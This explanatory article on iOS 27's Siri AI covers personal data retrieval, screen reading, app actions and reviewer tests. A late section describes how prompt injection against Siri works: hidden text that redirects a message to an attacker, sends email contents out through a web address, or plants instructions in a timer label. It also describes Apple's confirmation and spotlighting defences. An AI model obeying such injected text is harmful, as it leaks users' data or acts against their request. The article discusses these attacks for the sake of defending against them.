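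5. Answer. Siri should give the time in Boston. If the plane lands there at 7:40 pm, it is 5:40 pm in Denver, and a user who heard the Denver time would get to the airport two hours early.

Siri has to get all five steps right. If each succeeds 95% of the time, and failures at one step don't affect the others, the chance of a correct answer is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Almost a quarter of the answers would then be wrong or missing. With 99% accuracy at each step, about 95% of answers would be right. To get 99% of answers right, Siri would need about 99.8% accuracy at every step. These rates are only illustrative, but they help explain how Apple could have had working code in 2024 that was still far from ready to release.

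Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. If Siri finds nothing, the user knows to look for the flight in Mail, but if it picks the wrong flight, it can still give an exact and believable time. Showing the flight number or the original message would help the user catch the mistake. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) found that the released version often tells the user where it is looking, such as in messages or email. That is useful, but it doesn't show which of several emails Siri relied on.

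Published tests of this exact request on iOS 27 are hard to find. The closest is in Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026), where the reviewer asked Siri in a July beta for the details of an upcoming flight to London. Siri gave the correct flight with its departure and arrival times. This is good evidence that Siri can search for the relevant information and extract the details. But the test didn't require Siri to work out who Mom was, because the reviewer was the passenger, or to track the flight, because it was still a week away.

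Reviewers have seen Siri AI infer relationships and fetch current information from the web in other requests, so it seems capable of each individual step. How often it completes all five steps is unknown.

### Indexing after installation

Siri can find an email only after the device has added it to the Spotlight index. After an update to iOS 27, building that index can take hours or days, depending on how much data the device holds, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026). Apple published a support document on the subject in August 2026.

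Beta testers had similar or longer waits. Gizmodo reported a few days, and Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* (2026) reported several days. In *Siri AI Hands On*, Reece Rogers waited a little over a week for an iPhone to finish. People who updated in September may have had a shorter wait, because the earlier iOS 26.6 update included work on the Spotlight index "to prepare for iOS 27", according to release notes reported by Stuff.

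9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing* quotes Apple's advice that indexing finishes sooner when the device is idle, connected to power, and online through Wi-Fi or Ethernet. The index stays on the device, but the device may need the internet connection to download email or other data from a server first. This could make the wait longer for people with many years of mail.

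Each device builds its own index and doesn't share it. Someone who has just updated a phone and a laptop may get an answer from one and nothing from the other, even though both use the same email account. According to Apple's Mac support page *If searching your Mac returns unexpected results*, indexing also happens after later software updates and when the user installs new apps that allow their content to be indexed.

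Users can check whether a device is still working on its index:

- On a Mac, pressing Command-Space opens the search window, which shows a progress indicator at the top.
- On an iPhone or iPad, the Settings app may show a notice. 9to5Mac reports that the iPhone's notice doesn't include a percentage, though users can find one with the help of a Mac.
- Mail can show a separate notice if it hasn't finished with the user's email.

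Stuff noted a Macworld report that long index rebuilds had kept some personal context features from working as well as they should during the beta. If a reviewer finds that Siri misses an email in the first week, the search may be poor, or the email may not be indexed yet.

### Content from other companies' apps

Apple said in its June announcement that personal context covers third-party apps "when developers integrate with Spotlight". Siri can therefore use the messages someone keeps in a third-party app only if the app's developer supplies them to the Spotlight index.

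Apps usually do this with a framework called Core Spotlight. The app gives the system a searchable description of each item, such as its title, text and date, and updates or deletes the description when the item changes. The Eclectic Light Company, a blog about the Mac, has shown that Apple's Notes and Contacts use Core Spotlight, and has published quick tests to check whether an app does. Engadget found that users can block individual apps from Siri's results.

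During the beta, results varied from app to app:

- Crunchyroll, a streaming service for anime, worked for Engadget's reviewer. Typing the name of the series *Black Clover* into Siri brought up the episode that the reviewer had most recently been watching.
- Tesla's app worked for some people in the third developer beta. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported that Siri could give the remaining charge from electric car apps, and showed it using Tesla's. A colleague of Lovejoy's tried this with his own electric car, and it failed.
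- Gmail's app did not work for Engadget's reviewer, who had to use Apple's Mail app before Siri could find messages about deliveries.

The first two results don't show that Siri can find a detail in a long conversation in another company's messaging app. Siri shares its text box with ordinary Spotlight search, so the *Black Clover* result may have been a search match, not an answer from Siri's language model. A car's charge changes constantly, so the app probably supplied it on request instead of storing it in the index.

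Gmail is the most important of the three gaps because people keep things like flight bookings there. Users can get around it by adding their Gmail account to Apple's Mail app, which gives the phone its own copy of the emails to index, but this means setting up an app they may not otherwise want. The journalist Joanna Stern was so impressed by what Siri did with her data that she considered moving to Apple Mail, according to 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*.

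In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci was also puzzled in July that some third-party apps seemed to work with Siri before their developers had updated them for iOS 27, while others did not. He hoped more would work by September. Developers have had months to update their apps since these tests, so the Gmail result in particular may be out of date.

### Gizmodo's month with Siri AI

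Gizmodo's reviewer used the developer betas on an iPhone Air every day for just over a month, until the first public beta in July 2026. The London flight was one of several successes. The most impressive was Siri's answer to a question about the reviewer's girlfriend, whom the reviewer had never identified to Siri. Siri identified her and listed foods she liked, using entries in Notes and messages from when the couple started dating. It also said that she doesn't like salad.

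This request is harder than finding a confirmation number because the answer may be scattered across different places. Siri has to collect the remarks and decide which ones are about her tastes. It did something similar for a Father's Day present, when it found that the reviewer had considered buying AirPods 4.

Siri had more trouble with photos. It mistook the girlfriend for a sister a few times when the reviewer asked for group photos. When asked for photos with both sisters, it announced pictures of Jenny and Angela but showed only black space.

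These look like different faults. Siri gave names for the sisters, so the blank result was probably a bug in displaying the pictures, the sort Apple can fix before a release. Mistaking a girlfriend for a sister is an error of understanding. Siri had already answered correctly about her food, but that request used different evidence. Messages between a couple usually make the relationship clear, while a face in a group photo doesn't.

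Gizmodo's reviewer was enthusiastic about Siri AI and thought it was less likely than other chatbots to make things up when it drew on Apple's apps. The reviewer still worried about one day trusting it and suffering for it.

### Results from other reviewers

*iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026) was published on the day of the September release, but its results come from Moren's months with the beta. He asked about a pool party that his wife had texted him about, and Siri found the date and who would be there. One guest had an ambiguous name, and Siri identified the right person because their partner's name appeared nearby. This is very close to the lunch plans example that Apple promised in 2024, with the added difficulty of an ambiguous name.

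Moren also came close to the podcast request. While driving, he asked for the episode of *The Rest Is History* about the American Revolution. It was an old episode of a show he didn't subscribe to, but after a pause Siri found it, and it played when he said "Play that." Siri didn't have to find a recommendation first, as it would with Jamie's podcast. RedShark News describes a tester of the June beta who had Siri retrieve a TV show that a relative had recommended weeks earlier. Both parts of the Jamie request, finding the recommendation and playing the podcast, have therefore worked, but for different people and in separate requests.

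Other testers asked more open questions. At the beach, Stern asked the June beta what souvenirs to buy for her children. She thought the suggestions were "pretty dead-on", and Siri said it had learned about the children from Messages. Rogers asked what to do that day, and Siri brought up plans he had discussed with friends but never settled. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* reports that a similar question about the weekend brought up the user's calendar and an event from a marketing email, which Siri at first described only as "a ticketed show".

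These answers may well be useful, but they are weaker evidence of accurate retrieval than Moren's pool party example, because many souvenirs would suit a child while the party has only one correct date.

Viticci had much worse results after a month with the beta. He wrote in July that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples. He seems to have meant that Siri never used information about him to improve an answer, because he also found that it could reliably retrieve recent texts. Siri had trouble with older information. When he asked when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer, it found only a vague mention of a colleague resting after a break, though he knew the answer was in an email in his Mail app. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks, gave him the exact weeks in about a minute.

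In another test, Siri returned details of a trip he had taken the week before, and the panel that should have linked to the emails was empty. These faults would be serious in the flight request, because the user would get an out-of-date answer and have no easy way to see where it came from.

Techlicious also concluded that July's beta handled current information better than past information. When the reviewer asked for the latest transaction in Messages, Siri gave an earlier payment from the same day and found the right one only after being corrected. It found no calls from a contact who had phoned several times in recent weeks and months. It also found no completed reminders about calling an accountant, though there were several. Some of the contact's calls were quite recent, so age can't be the whole explanation. Siri may have been unable to search the call history, or may have looked only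 at unfinished reminders.

Siri could sometimes find old material. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) reports that the first beta found a preorder email from the previous November. Benjamin Mayo, in *The New Siri AI*, judged a later beta "solid at personal context queries". Reviewers' results probably differed for several reasons, including which beta they used, how much mail they keep and whether their phones had finished indexing. Viticci asked whether the index can handle many years of content from dozens of apps. A bigger collection contains more emails that resemble the right one, so Siri needs better ranking to find it.

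Apple may have improved this by September, but finding details in old emails and photos, as it now advertises, is difficult, and Moren's examples don't show whether Siri can do it.

Photo searches have mostly worked when the user describes something distinctive. Engadget's reviewer used Siri to find passport headshots and pictures of nieces. Rogers asked for photos of eating hot pot with friends and received the right ones, along with several of the group in a hot tub. Extra photos do little harm, because the user can see at once that they don't belong.

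## Reading what is on the screen

Siri has to work out what is on the display and which part of it the user means, but it doesn't have to search for a message that is already open. In Apple's 2024 example of onscreen awareness, a friend texts a new address and the user says, "Add this address to his contact card." Apple promised that Siri would understand and act on content "in more apps over time".

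The 2026 version can read the screen even in apps whose developers haven't added support for it. It still needs the app's support to act on an item on the screen, such as a song in a list. Early testers had good results with questions about the screen, but none of those quoted here tried the address request.

### What the 2024 design asked of apps

When an app draws a message on the display, the operating system doesn't automatically identify one line as the sender's name and another as an address. Apple's 2024 plan relied mostly on apps to supply this information. Apps that used Apple's standard text system would share their visible text without extra work, but developers had to write code to share other content.

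Apple gave developers the tools in November 2024, in a test version of iOS 18.2. Apple documentation quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024) said Siri could retrieve an app's onscreen content when the user asked about it or wanted to act on it. heise online's *App Intents API* predicted that the feature would arrive by spring 2025 and noted that developers would have to prepare their apps in a particular way. So "over time" depended partly on how soon developers did that work.

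While this feature was late, Apple shipped simpler ones that worked from pictures of the screen. In iOS 18.2, Siri could answer a question about a photo by passing a screenshot to ChatGPT, according to MacRumors. In 2025 Apple added Visual Intelligence to the iPhone's screenshot tool. Engadget's *iOS 26 screenshots could be an intriguing preview* (2025) found this similar to the promised onscreen awareness, though not quite the same. The user had to take a screenshot first, but the app on the screen didn't have to supply anything.

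### How Siri reads the screen in 2026

Siri AI combines the two approaches. In a developer talk published by Apple (2026), the engineer Antonio Cancio said that Siri understands the text on the screen when someone starts a request, but that this understanding is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels".

Siri AI can interpret pictures as well as text. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) gives the example of asking where a photo on Instagram was taken. Text recognition alone couldn't provide the answer unless the post named the place, so Siri needs a model that can interpret images. Apple hasn't explained whether this model processes every snapshot of the screen or only those where the text isn't enough.

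Apps can add to the snapshot by supplying entities. An entity is a structured description of one item, such as a message with its text, author and identifier. The developer attaches each entity to the part of the screen that shows the item, so Siri can identify and locate it. Cancio demonstrated this with CosmoTunes, a sample music app.

| What the user wants to do in CosmoTunes | With the pixels alone | With entities from the app |
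|---|---|---|
| Ask about text on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Play "the third one" in a list | No | Yes |
| Ask about an artist whose name isn't showing | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Refer to a song they selected and then scrolled past | No | Yes, if the developer annotates the whole list |

Much of this continues the 2024 design. Apple's current documentation on the subject covers iOS 18.2 and later, and Apple still offers an older method for apps that have to run on earlier systems. The main change is that Siri can now read the screen even if an app's developer does nothing to support it.

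### Do image-reading models make custom code unnecessary?

On the day Apple announced Siri AI, Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it sounded as if Apple would use vision models, which are language models that accept images, to extract information from the screen. He wrote that this "neatly sidesteps" the need for every existing app to ship custom code, and that such models were much less mature in June 2024. Willison was inferring this approach from Apple's announcement and hadn't tried the software. He said he would believe Apple's claims when he saw them working.

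He was largely right about questions. The Instagram example appeared two days after the announcement, so Instagram had had almost no time to add support for the new Siri. A month later, BGR's *5 Siri AI Features That Will Change How You Use Your iPhone* described asking Siri what someone meant by a message or what to pay attention to in an article. In the reviewer's experience, Siri understood the context and interpreted it properly.

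Apple's documentation contradicts him on actions. Cancio said that without entities Siri "can't act on the tracks shown", even though it can read their titles. A picture of a song title isn't enough for Siri to identify the item to play in the app's library. If the app doesn't provide an action, Siri also can't tap the app's buttons instead.

In a useful intermediate case, Siri takes text from one app and uses it in another. A hands-on report carried by TechYes (2026) found that a request like "add these events to my calendar" consistently made Siri refer to the screen. If the events are on a concert hall's web page, Siri can read the dates from the pixels without the website supplying anything, but the calendar app has to offer an action for creating events.

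Willison's argument therefore holds for apps that people only want to read from. Developers still have to write code for Siri to play, edit or forward items in their apps. But this is a big improvement on 2024, because many questions about what is on the screen need no action in the app.

### The potluck request, step by step

In Apple's June 2026 example, a user receives a text about a potluck, brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Suppose the messages on the screen say that the meal is on Saturday, Priya is making a salad, and two guests are vegetarian. The user asks, "What should I bring?"

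1. Siri reads the visible messages. The pixels are enough, because it only needs the text.
2. It connects the question with the potluck. The user hasn't mentioned a meal, so Siri has to recognise that the question is about the screen.
3. It suggests dishes. A good answer would avoid meat and another salad. The ideas can come from the model's own knowledge or from the web.
4. The user picks a vegetable lasagne and asks for a recipe, which Siri finds or writes.
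5. The user says, "Add that to Notes." Siri calls an action in Notes to save the recipe.

Only the first two steps require Siri to read the screen. The last step is the only one that changes anything in an app, and by then "that" refers to a recipe in the conversation with Siri, so the messages could be off the screen. Siri never has to act in Messages. This makes the potluck example easier than the 2024 address request, where Siri has to copy the address from the screen to the right person's contact card.

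A mistake at the first step can also go unnoticed if the last step succeeds. If Siri misreads or overlooks the line about the vegetarians, it can still save a recipe for beef lasagne in Notes. The user might see it there and conclude that everything had worked.

BGR's reviewer came closest to testing this. When the reviewer was making plans with friends, Siri helped with the party and suggested what to bring. Once the plans were set, it suggested adding them to Calendar or Reminders, based on the messages. The test covered the reading and the brainstorming, but not the recipe in Notes.

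Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) describes a similar Apple demonstration in which Siri took camping recommendations from an email and added them to a packing list in Notes. This is a little harder than saving a recipe, because Siri has to find an existing note and add to it without damaging its contents.

### The 2024 address request on the 2026 system

Suppose a friend named Dan texts, "We finally moved! 48 Alder Street, Apt 3." With the message open, the user says, "Add this address to his contact card."

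1. Read the address. The snapshot contains it, but it may also contain another address, such as that of a restaurant where they plan to meet. Dan has left out the city and postal code, so Siri must either save an incomplete address or fill in the rest.
2. Work out who "he" is. Here it is Dan, whose name is at the top of the conversation. If Dan had written, "Mike's new place is 48 Alder Street," it would be Mike, whose name appears only in the message.
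3. Find the contact card. The pixels show only the name "Dan", and the user may know three people called Dan. An entity can settle this if it includes the sender's phone number or email address. Otherwise, Siri can ask the user to choose.
4. Change the card. Siri needs an action in the Contacts app that adds an address to an existing card. It also has to decide whether to keep or replace the old one.

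Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) describes how apps can pass a person's details to each other in the third and fourth steps. It divides requests across apps into understanding what is on the screen and transferring it to another app. The first app exports the person in a standard format, with details such as a name and an email address. The receiving app can either match these to an existing entry or create a new one. For the address request, it has to find a match, or the user will end up with two cards for Dan.

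Siri may make the change without asking first. Cancio said Siri can skip confirmation for content that belongs only to the user, such as a personal calendar event. If Siri treats contact cards the same way, the user might not notice a wrong address until they mail something there.

The closest test of the second half comes from a forum user, iFanaddic, in *The Siri AI Data Sources Testing and Discovery Thread*, who tried the first beta in June on an iPhone 16 Pro. Asked to remember that a certain person was the user's boss, Siri added this to the contact card, so it could find and edit a card. The TechYes report shows the first half, because Siri took details from the screen and used them in another app. The address request therefore probably works in a simple case, but neither test showed whether Siri can work out who "his" refers to.

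### Where screen reading falls short

The most basic limit is that a snapshot leaves out anything the user would have to scroll to see. In the potluck conversation, someone may have mentioned a guest's nut allergy twenty messages earlier. If Siri relies only on the screen, it may recommend a pecan pie. It could find the message by searching the user's texts, but it would first have to determine that a search was needed.

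Entities help only partly with this. If a developer attaches an entity to each row of a list, Siri loses the entity when its row leaves the screen. If the developer annotates the whole list instead, Siri can still find items that the user selected before scrolling away. That would help someone who has selected five songs, but Siri still wouldn't find an allergy mentioned in an off-screen message that nobody selected.

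Long documents have the same problem on a larger scale. If a phone shows half a page of a 30-page home inspection report, the snapshot covers less than 2% of it. A summary of that half page could sound complete but leave out a leaking roof described on page 19. An app can avoid this by supplying the whole document. BGR's article test went well, but the review doesn't mention how long the article was or whether the answer drew on parts off the screen.

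Users can give the assistant more than the visible page in two ways. They can attach the document to a conversation with the "+" button, as MacRumors notes, or they can set up the ChatGPT extension, open the file and ask Siri to have ChatGPT summarise it. For the second method, Apple's *iPhone User Guide* gives the example of a home inspection report open in the Files app.

Siri may also have all the right content and still choose the wrong item when a user says "this" or "the third one". Cancio warned that if Siri can't understand the items on the screen quickly enough, it may ask the user to clarify or "play something else entirely". He advised developers to let Siri fetch a short text description of each item first, instead of loading everything about it from a database. Users can avoid some of the ambiguity by selecting the text or image they mean before they ask.

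Some banking and video apps block screenshots, and none of the reviewers quoted here tried Siri's screen reading on one. That block might also hide the pixels from Siri, but Siri's access to the screen may not follow the same rules as ordinary screenshots.

### When Siri looks, and what users can turn off

According to Cancio's description, Siri reads the screen at the start of a request, which suggests that it doesn't monitor the screen continuously. He didn't say whether it reads the screen again when the user scrolls and asks a follow-up question.

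Apple's privacy page dated October 26, 2026 has no separate rules for screen content. Siri can therefore presumably send what it reads on the screen to Private Cloud Compute, as it can with text from an email.

The Siri settings that Apple describes in its iOS 27 guide don't include a switch for onscreen awareness alone. The nearest options do other things:

- "Learn from this App" controls whether Siri learns how someone uses an app in order to make suggestions.
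- The Excluded Apps list stops Siri from using information that an app contributes and from taking actions in it. Apple doesn't mention the screen in its description.
- Automatic Visual Look Up identifies objects and places in screenshots. Turning it off doesn't appear to affect what Siri reads during a request.
- Confirm Requests makes the iPhone ask before it sends anything to ChatGPT.

The first of these may do less than its name suggests. A user in the forum thread that iFanaddic started turned it off for Safari and Apple's Home app, but Siri could still read the browsing history and control the user's home. The test was on the first beta, so Apple may have changed this since, and it didn't involve the screen.

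Users can prevent screen reading completely by turning off Siri. If they only want to keep one message or document private, it is simpler to close it before starting a request.

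## Taking actions in and across apps

In June 2024 Apple promised that Siri would take "hundreds of new actions" in Apple's own apps and other companies' apps. Apple (2024) gave two examples: "Bring up that article about cicadas from my Reading List" and "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia". The first request only opens an article, so a mistake wastes a few seconds. The second finds photos in one app and sends them to another person through a second app, so a mistake is much harder to undo.

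Siri AI can handle both kinds of request, but only through actions that an app's developer has written for it. If there is no suitable action, Siri can tell the user which buttons to press but can't press them itself. In its June 2026 announcement, Apple promised "even more systemwide app actions", such as drafting an email from scratch or editing and sharing a set of photos. It gave no number to compare with the "hundreds" of 2024.

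### How an app declares an action

Developers describe their apps' actions with App Intents. Each intent contains the code for one action, a description of what it does, and a list of the details it needs, called parameters. Sending a message, for example, requires a recipient and some content. Entities are structured descriptions of the things that actions work on, such as contacts and photos. They also help Siri identify items on the screen.

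An intent alone makes an action available in places like Spotlight and Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations. When Apple announced Siri AI, an action also had to follow a schema, Apple's template for a common type of action, for the new assistant to use it. Apple groups schemas into domains such as mail, photos and messages. The schema for sending a message specifies the parameters, and Apple has already trained its model to recognise the many ways people ask to send one.

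In Apple's sample messaging app, UnicornChat, a user might say, "Ask Glow what movies she recommends," or "Message Glow and find out what I should watch." For both requests, the model has to fill in the same two parameters: Glow as the recipient and a question about movies as the content. The developer doesn't have to predict either sentence, whereas with App Shortcuts, an older method that still works, the developer has to supply the phrases that start an action.

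Apple's schemas don't cover every app. At a WWDC question session, one developer said their time-tracking app didn't quite fit the schemas for timers or calendars, and another pointed out that there was no schema for finance (Apple, 2026). Apple's engineers suggested a general search action for such apps. If a user asks to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, Siri can open the app's search results, and the user completes the order there.

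Apple has since begun to remove this restriction. In November, it announced a developer preview, part of the iOS 27.3 beta, that lets Siri carry out any custom action an app declares (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*).

| What the developer provides | Siri AI as released in September | November developer preview |
|---|---|---|
| An action that follows a schema | Carries it out from free wording | No change announced |
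| A custom action without a schema | Runs it if the developer has set up a phrase for it | Carries it out from free wording |
| A search action | Opens the app's search results | No change announced |
| No action | May explain the steps to the user | No change announced |

The preview also adds skills, which teach Siri how to combine several actions. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whom Tsai quotes, describes them as bundles of text files with guidance for Siri. A restaurant app's skill might tell Siri to check for a free table before booking. In June a developer asked Apple's engineers why they hadn't chosen this more flexible approach, which AI companies such as Anthropic already used. The engineers defended schemas as more consistent and safer, but less than five months later Apple offered skills as well.

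Users will have to wait for apps that use the preview. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers can test their work internally now but can't submit it to the App Store until spring.

### The barbecue request, step by step

Suppose the user took 40 photos on Saturday. Of these, 25 show the barbecue, and the rest show an apartment the user was viewing and the label on a prescription. On Tuesday the user says, "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." Apple's developer talks describe the separate mechanisms, and together they suggest this sequence:

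1. Find the photos. The date narrows the search to 40 photos. Siri then has to pick out the 25 from the barbecue by what they show, since the user probably hasn't labelled them.
2. Identify Malia. If the user knows two people with that name, Siri may ask which one.
3. Choose an app and an action. "Send" could mean a text message or an email. Apps can tell the system when people do something in them by hand, which Apple calls an interaction donation. If the user usually writes to Malia in a particular app, Siri can learn to use that one.
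4. Transfer the photos. The Photos app has to export them in a format that the messaging app accepts. Siri can then fill in the parameters of the sending action, with Malia as the recipient and the 25 photos as attachments.
5. Send the message. Siri may first show the user what it is about to send and ask for confirmation.

The chain works because the result of one step becomes a parameter of a later one. The Photos app supplies the pictures, the messaging app sends them, and the language model determines how to combine these steps, so no developer has to write a "send barbecue photos" action. This is the main advantage over the older Siri, which needed much more specific commands.

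It also means that a mistake in the search carries over into the message. When Siri only displays photos, an extra one does little harm, but here it could send Malia the user's prescription. Suppose each photo that Siri selects has a 2% chance of not belonging, independently of the others. The chance that a set of 25 contains at least one wrong photo is:

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40

A search that judges 98% of individual photos correctly would still make at least one mistake in two sets out of five. The 98% figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the user should check a large set before Siri sends it.

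MacRumors lists a very similar request, "Send all the photos from today to Eric", among its examples of what Siri AI can do in apps. This one is easier because Siri can select the photos by date alone, without having to recognise a barbecue.

### How chained requests went in tests

David Sparks, who writes about Apple products, tried several chains of actions within days of the June 2026 keynote. In MacSparky's *The New Siri Doesn’t Suck*, he describes asking Siri for the email about some shirts he had ordered, without naming the shop. Siri found the receipt from REI, an outdoor retailer, and when he asked, turned it into a note with the purchase details. Sparks then asked for a reminder to research solar panels, with a link to an existing note. Siri created the reminder but left out the link, and a few of his other requests stalled.

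Gizmodo's reviewer had a similar result with the Father's Day request, which asked Siri to find things the reviewer's father liked and draft an email to the reviewer's mother suggesting a present. Siri found the AirPods and wrote the draft, but missed the part about sending it to her.

In both cases Siri completed most of the task but left out a detail connecting it to a note or a person. The causes may differ. The action for editing a reminder may not have accepted a link to a note, in which case a better model wouldn't have helped. An email action needs a recipient field, so leaving out the mother looks more like a model error or a bug in the beta. Either way, the user has to check the result, which reduces the time saved.

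Shorter chains of actions seem to work well. In *The New Siri AI*, Benjamin Mayo describes looking at a place in Maps and telling Siri to add it to the calendar for the weekend, which it did without further help. Mayo had found filling in all the fields by hand too much trouble. Viticci reported in MacStories that Siri could often carry out several requests at once, such as setting multiple timers with a single command.

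### What happens when there is no action

Mayo found Siri competent at acting on the phone, provided the user knew which actions it could perform. Siri could usually find and use a suitable action if the app had declared one, but otherwise it could often only give the user steps to follow. Mayo notes that this applies to Apple's own apps and system settings as much as to other companies' apps.

Gizmodo's reviewer asked Siri AI to show how much storage was left on the iPhone. Siri pointed to the Settings app and listed the menus to tap through. Apple had already added this kind of device help to Siri in 2024, so on this request Siri AI did little more than its predecessor was supposed to do.

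The reviewer also asked Siri to rotate a photo to the left, but Siri opened the crop tool and told the reviewer to rotate it. This fault differs from the one Mayo describes because rotating a photo was on Apple's list of actions for Siri. The model may have chosen the wrong action, or the right one may not have worked properly in the beta. Siri therefore needs a declared action to complete a task, but having one doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

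### Agents that operate the computer directly

Some other AI products can press an app's buttons themselves. Mayo's examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex on the Mac, which can move the mouse and run system commands until they finish a job. Typically, the model receives a picture of the screen and chooses a click or keystroke, the software performs it, and the cycle repeats with a new picture. To rotate a photo, such an agent would open the picture, click Edit and then click the rotate button, without the photo app's developer having to provide anything.

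The drawback is that a one-step action becomes a series of clicks, any of which can go wrong. An update may have moved a button, or a dialog box may cover it. When Siri calls a declared action, the app's own code performs it, so the button's position doesn't matter.

Axios argued that Apple was late, delivering the assistant it had promised two years earlier after its rivals had moved on to agents that write code, search through files, use apps and handle office work. Federighi told reporters in June that it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks usefully, but that everyone was now building on agentic designs.

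Viticci, who relies on such agents for his work, spent his first couple of weeks with the beta trying to replace Codex with Siri AI. He gave up and concluded that this first version wasn't an agent. But he came to think it was the wrong comparison, because Apple was making a better Siri for ordinary users rather than a tool for people like him.

### The case for a fixed set of actions

Apple's engineers gave several reasons for schemas at the June question session. Someone who has learned to send messages with Siri in one app can do it the same way in another. Apple can add support for a new language once, instead of asking every developer to do it. Schemas also identify the type of action about to run, so the system can request confirmation before sending money, for instance. If the system instead clicked a point on the screen, it would first have to work out that the button there was labeled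 "Pay".

Another advantage is the built-in access that Viticci thought no competitor could match. Stratechery's *The iPhone’s Last Stand* also says a trusted platform has a massive advantage, since Siri can combine personal information with the actions apps offer. Gruber made a similar point on Daring Fireball in March 2025, naming Google as the only other company in nearly as good a position. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Axios that Apple was probably right to put privacy, security and trust first for consumers, even if this took longer. Wang thought software developers would be less patient.

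Manton Reece (2026), a developer, expects Siri's reliance on apps to work for now and to appeal to some people for its privacy. But he doubts the approach will last, because he thinks an assistant built on apps can't work well across platforms. Someone with an iPhone and a Windows PC, for example, can't use Siri's iPhone actions on the PC.

For tasks the catalogue covers, Apple's approach seems better for a phone because it needs fewer steps and the system can check a risky action before it runs. But caution doesn't explain all the gaps. Showing how much storage is left puts nothing at risk, and Apple could write that action itself. Letting developers add any action will help with other companies' apps, if the developers do the work. Viticci, whom Tsai quotes, wrote in November that Siri AI could now work with any type of app. Mayo can imagine Apple eventually letting Siri control the interface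 too, which could fill the remaining gaps while declared actions handle everything else.

### When text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the assistant can act. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in one prompt and cannot always tell which parts are instructions.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers from June 2026, distinguishes two possible effects:

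- Data poisoning changes the details of an action. The user asks Siri to message their mother, but the hidden text causes it to send the message to the attacker.
- Action poisoning changes which action runs. The user asks for a summary of an email, but the hidden text makes the assistant open a web page and pass the email's contents to the attacker in the address.

In the barbecue request, data poisoning could replace Malia with a stranger, and action poisoning could delete the photos instead of sending them.

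The talk borrows Willison's rule that the most dangerous combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. Siri AI has all three. Apple told developers that preventing these attacks was still an active research area, so for now they should work out how exposed their apps are and reduce the risk.

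### Did this contribute to the delay?

When Simon Willison commented on the Daring Fireball post about the delay in March 2025, he had only a "hunch" that prompt injection had something to do with it. He had written in November 2023 about the danger prompt injection posed to personal assistants, and had seen nothing since that brought the problem closer to being solved. The idea spread among developers, and heise online's *Better AI Siri* mentioned it alongside a Bloomberg report that several senior Apple employees were unhappy with the quality of the new features.

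More evidence for the quality explanation appeared within a week. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) highlighted a passage from Bloomberg's account of the leaked Siri meeting. Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker blamed quality problems and that Apple had found the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

Poor quality is enough to explain the delay, because a Siri that failed on at least one request in five wasn't ready to release, however secure it was. Security may still have added to the work. In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, an engineer said Apple had spent a lot of time reducing the risk of prompt injection while developing Siri AI. The engineer didn't say when Apple did this work or whether it delayed the release.

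### Apple's protections

The most important protection is a check after the model chooses an action but before the action runs. Each schema has a risk rating based on what the action could do, such as destroy data (as deleting photos does) or send out private information. The system considers this rating together with the current situation. If it judges the overall risk to be high, it asks the user to confirm and runs the action only if they do.

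The situation matters because even a harmless action can help an attacker. In Apple's example, hidden text could make the model write a new instruction in the label of a kitchen timer. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, that instruction enters another prompt.

Siri also treats shared content more strictly than private content. For example, it may ask before changing a calendar event with other attendees. Siri treats an item as private unless the app identifies it as shared.

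Apple has documented several other measures:

- Some actions require the user to unlock the device first, so that someone who picks up a locked phone can't run them through Siri. Developers can make this rule stricter for their own apps but can't weaken the default that comes with a schema.
- A technique called spotlighting marks text from untrusted sources in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to obey it. Apple warns that an attacker may be able to write text that defeats the marking.
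- When Siri passes data to another company's app, it is supposed to include only what the request needs.

Apple advises developers to rely first on measures that work the same way every time, such as confirmations, because they are easier to check than a model's judgement. A confirmation should work well for the barbecue request if it clearly shows the recipient and the photos, because the user would notice a stranger's name. Confirmations would be less effective if Siri asked so often that people tapped without reading. Apple hasn't published a full list of the actions that trigger a confirmation, and its engineers usually say that Siri "may" or "can" ask.

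The November preview makes this protection harder to apply. Apple explained in the June talk that an action gets its risk rating from its schema, but a custom action may not have a schema. Siri will need another way to recognise when such an action spends the user's money.

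## Answering general questions from the web

In 2024 Apple promised to link Siri to ChatGPT, which would answer questions on any topic if the user agreed. Siri AI goes beyond that promise by searching the web and writing the answer with Apple's own models. Reviewers found the answers good enough for everyday questions, but their tests are too small to show how accurate the answers are.

### How the older Siri used ChatGPT

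The ChatGPT link arrived in iOS 18.2 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, as MacStories reported. It was free, and users didn't need a ChatGPT account. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a page from December 2025, describes two ways for a question to reach ChatGPT:

- If the user asked for ChatGPT by name, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", Siri sent the request straight there.
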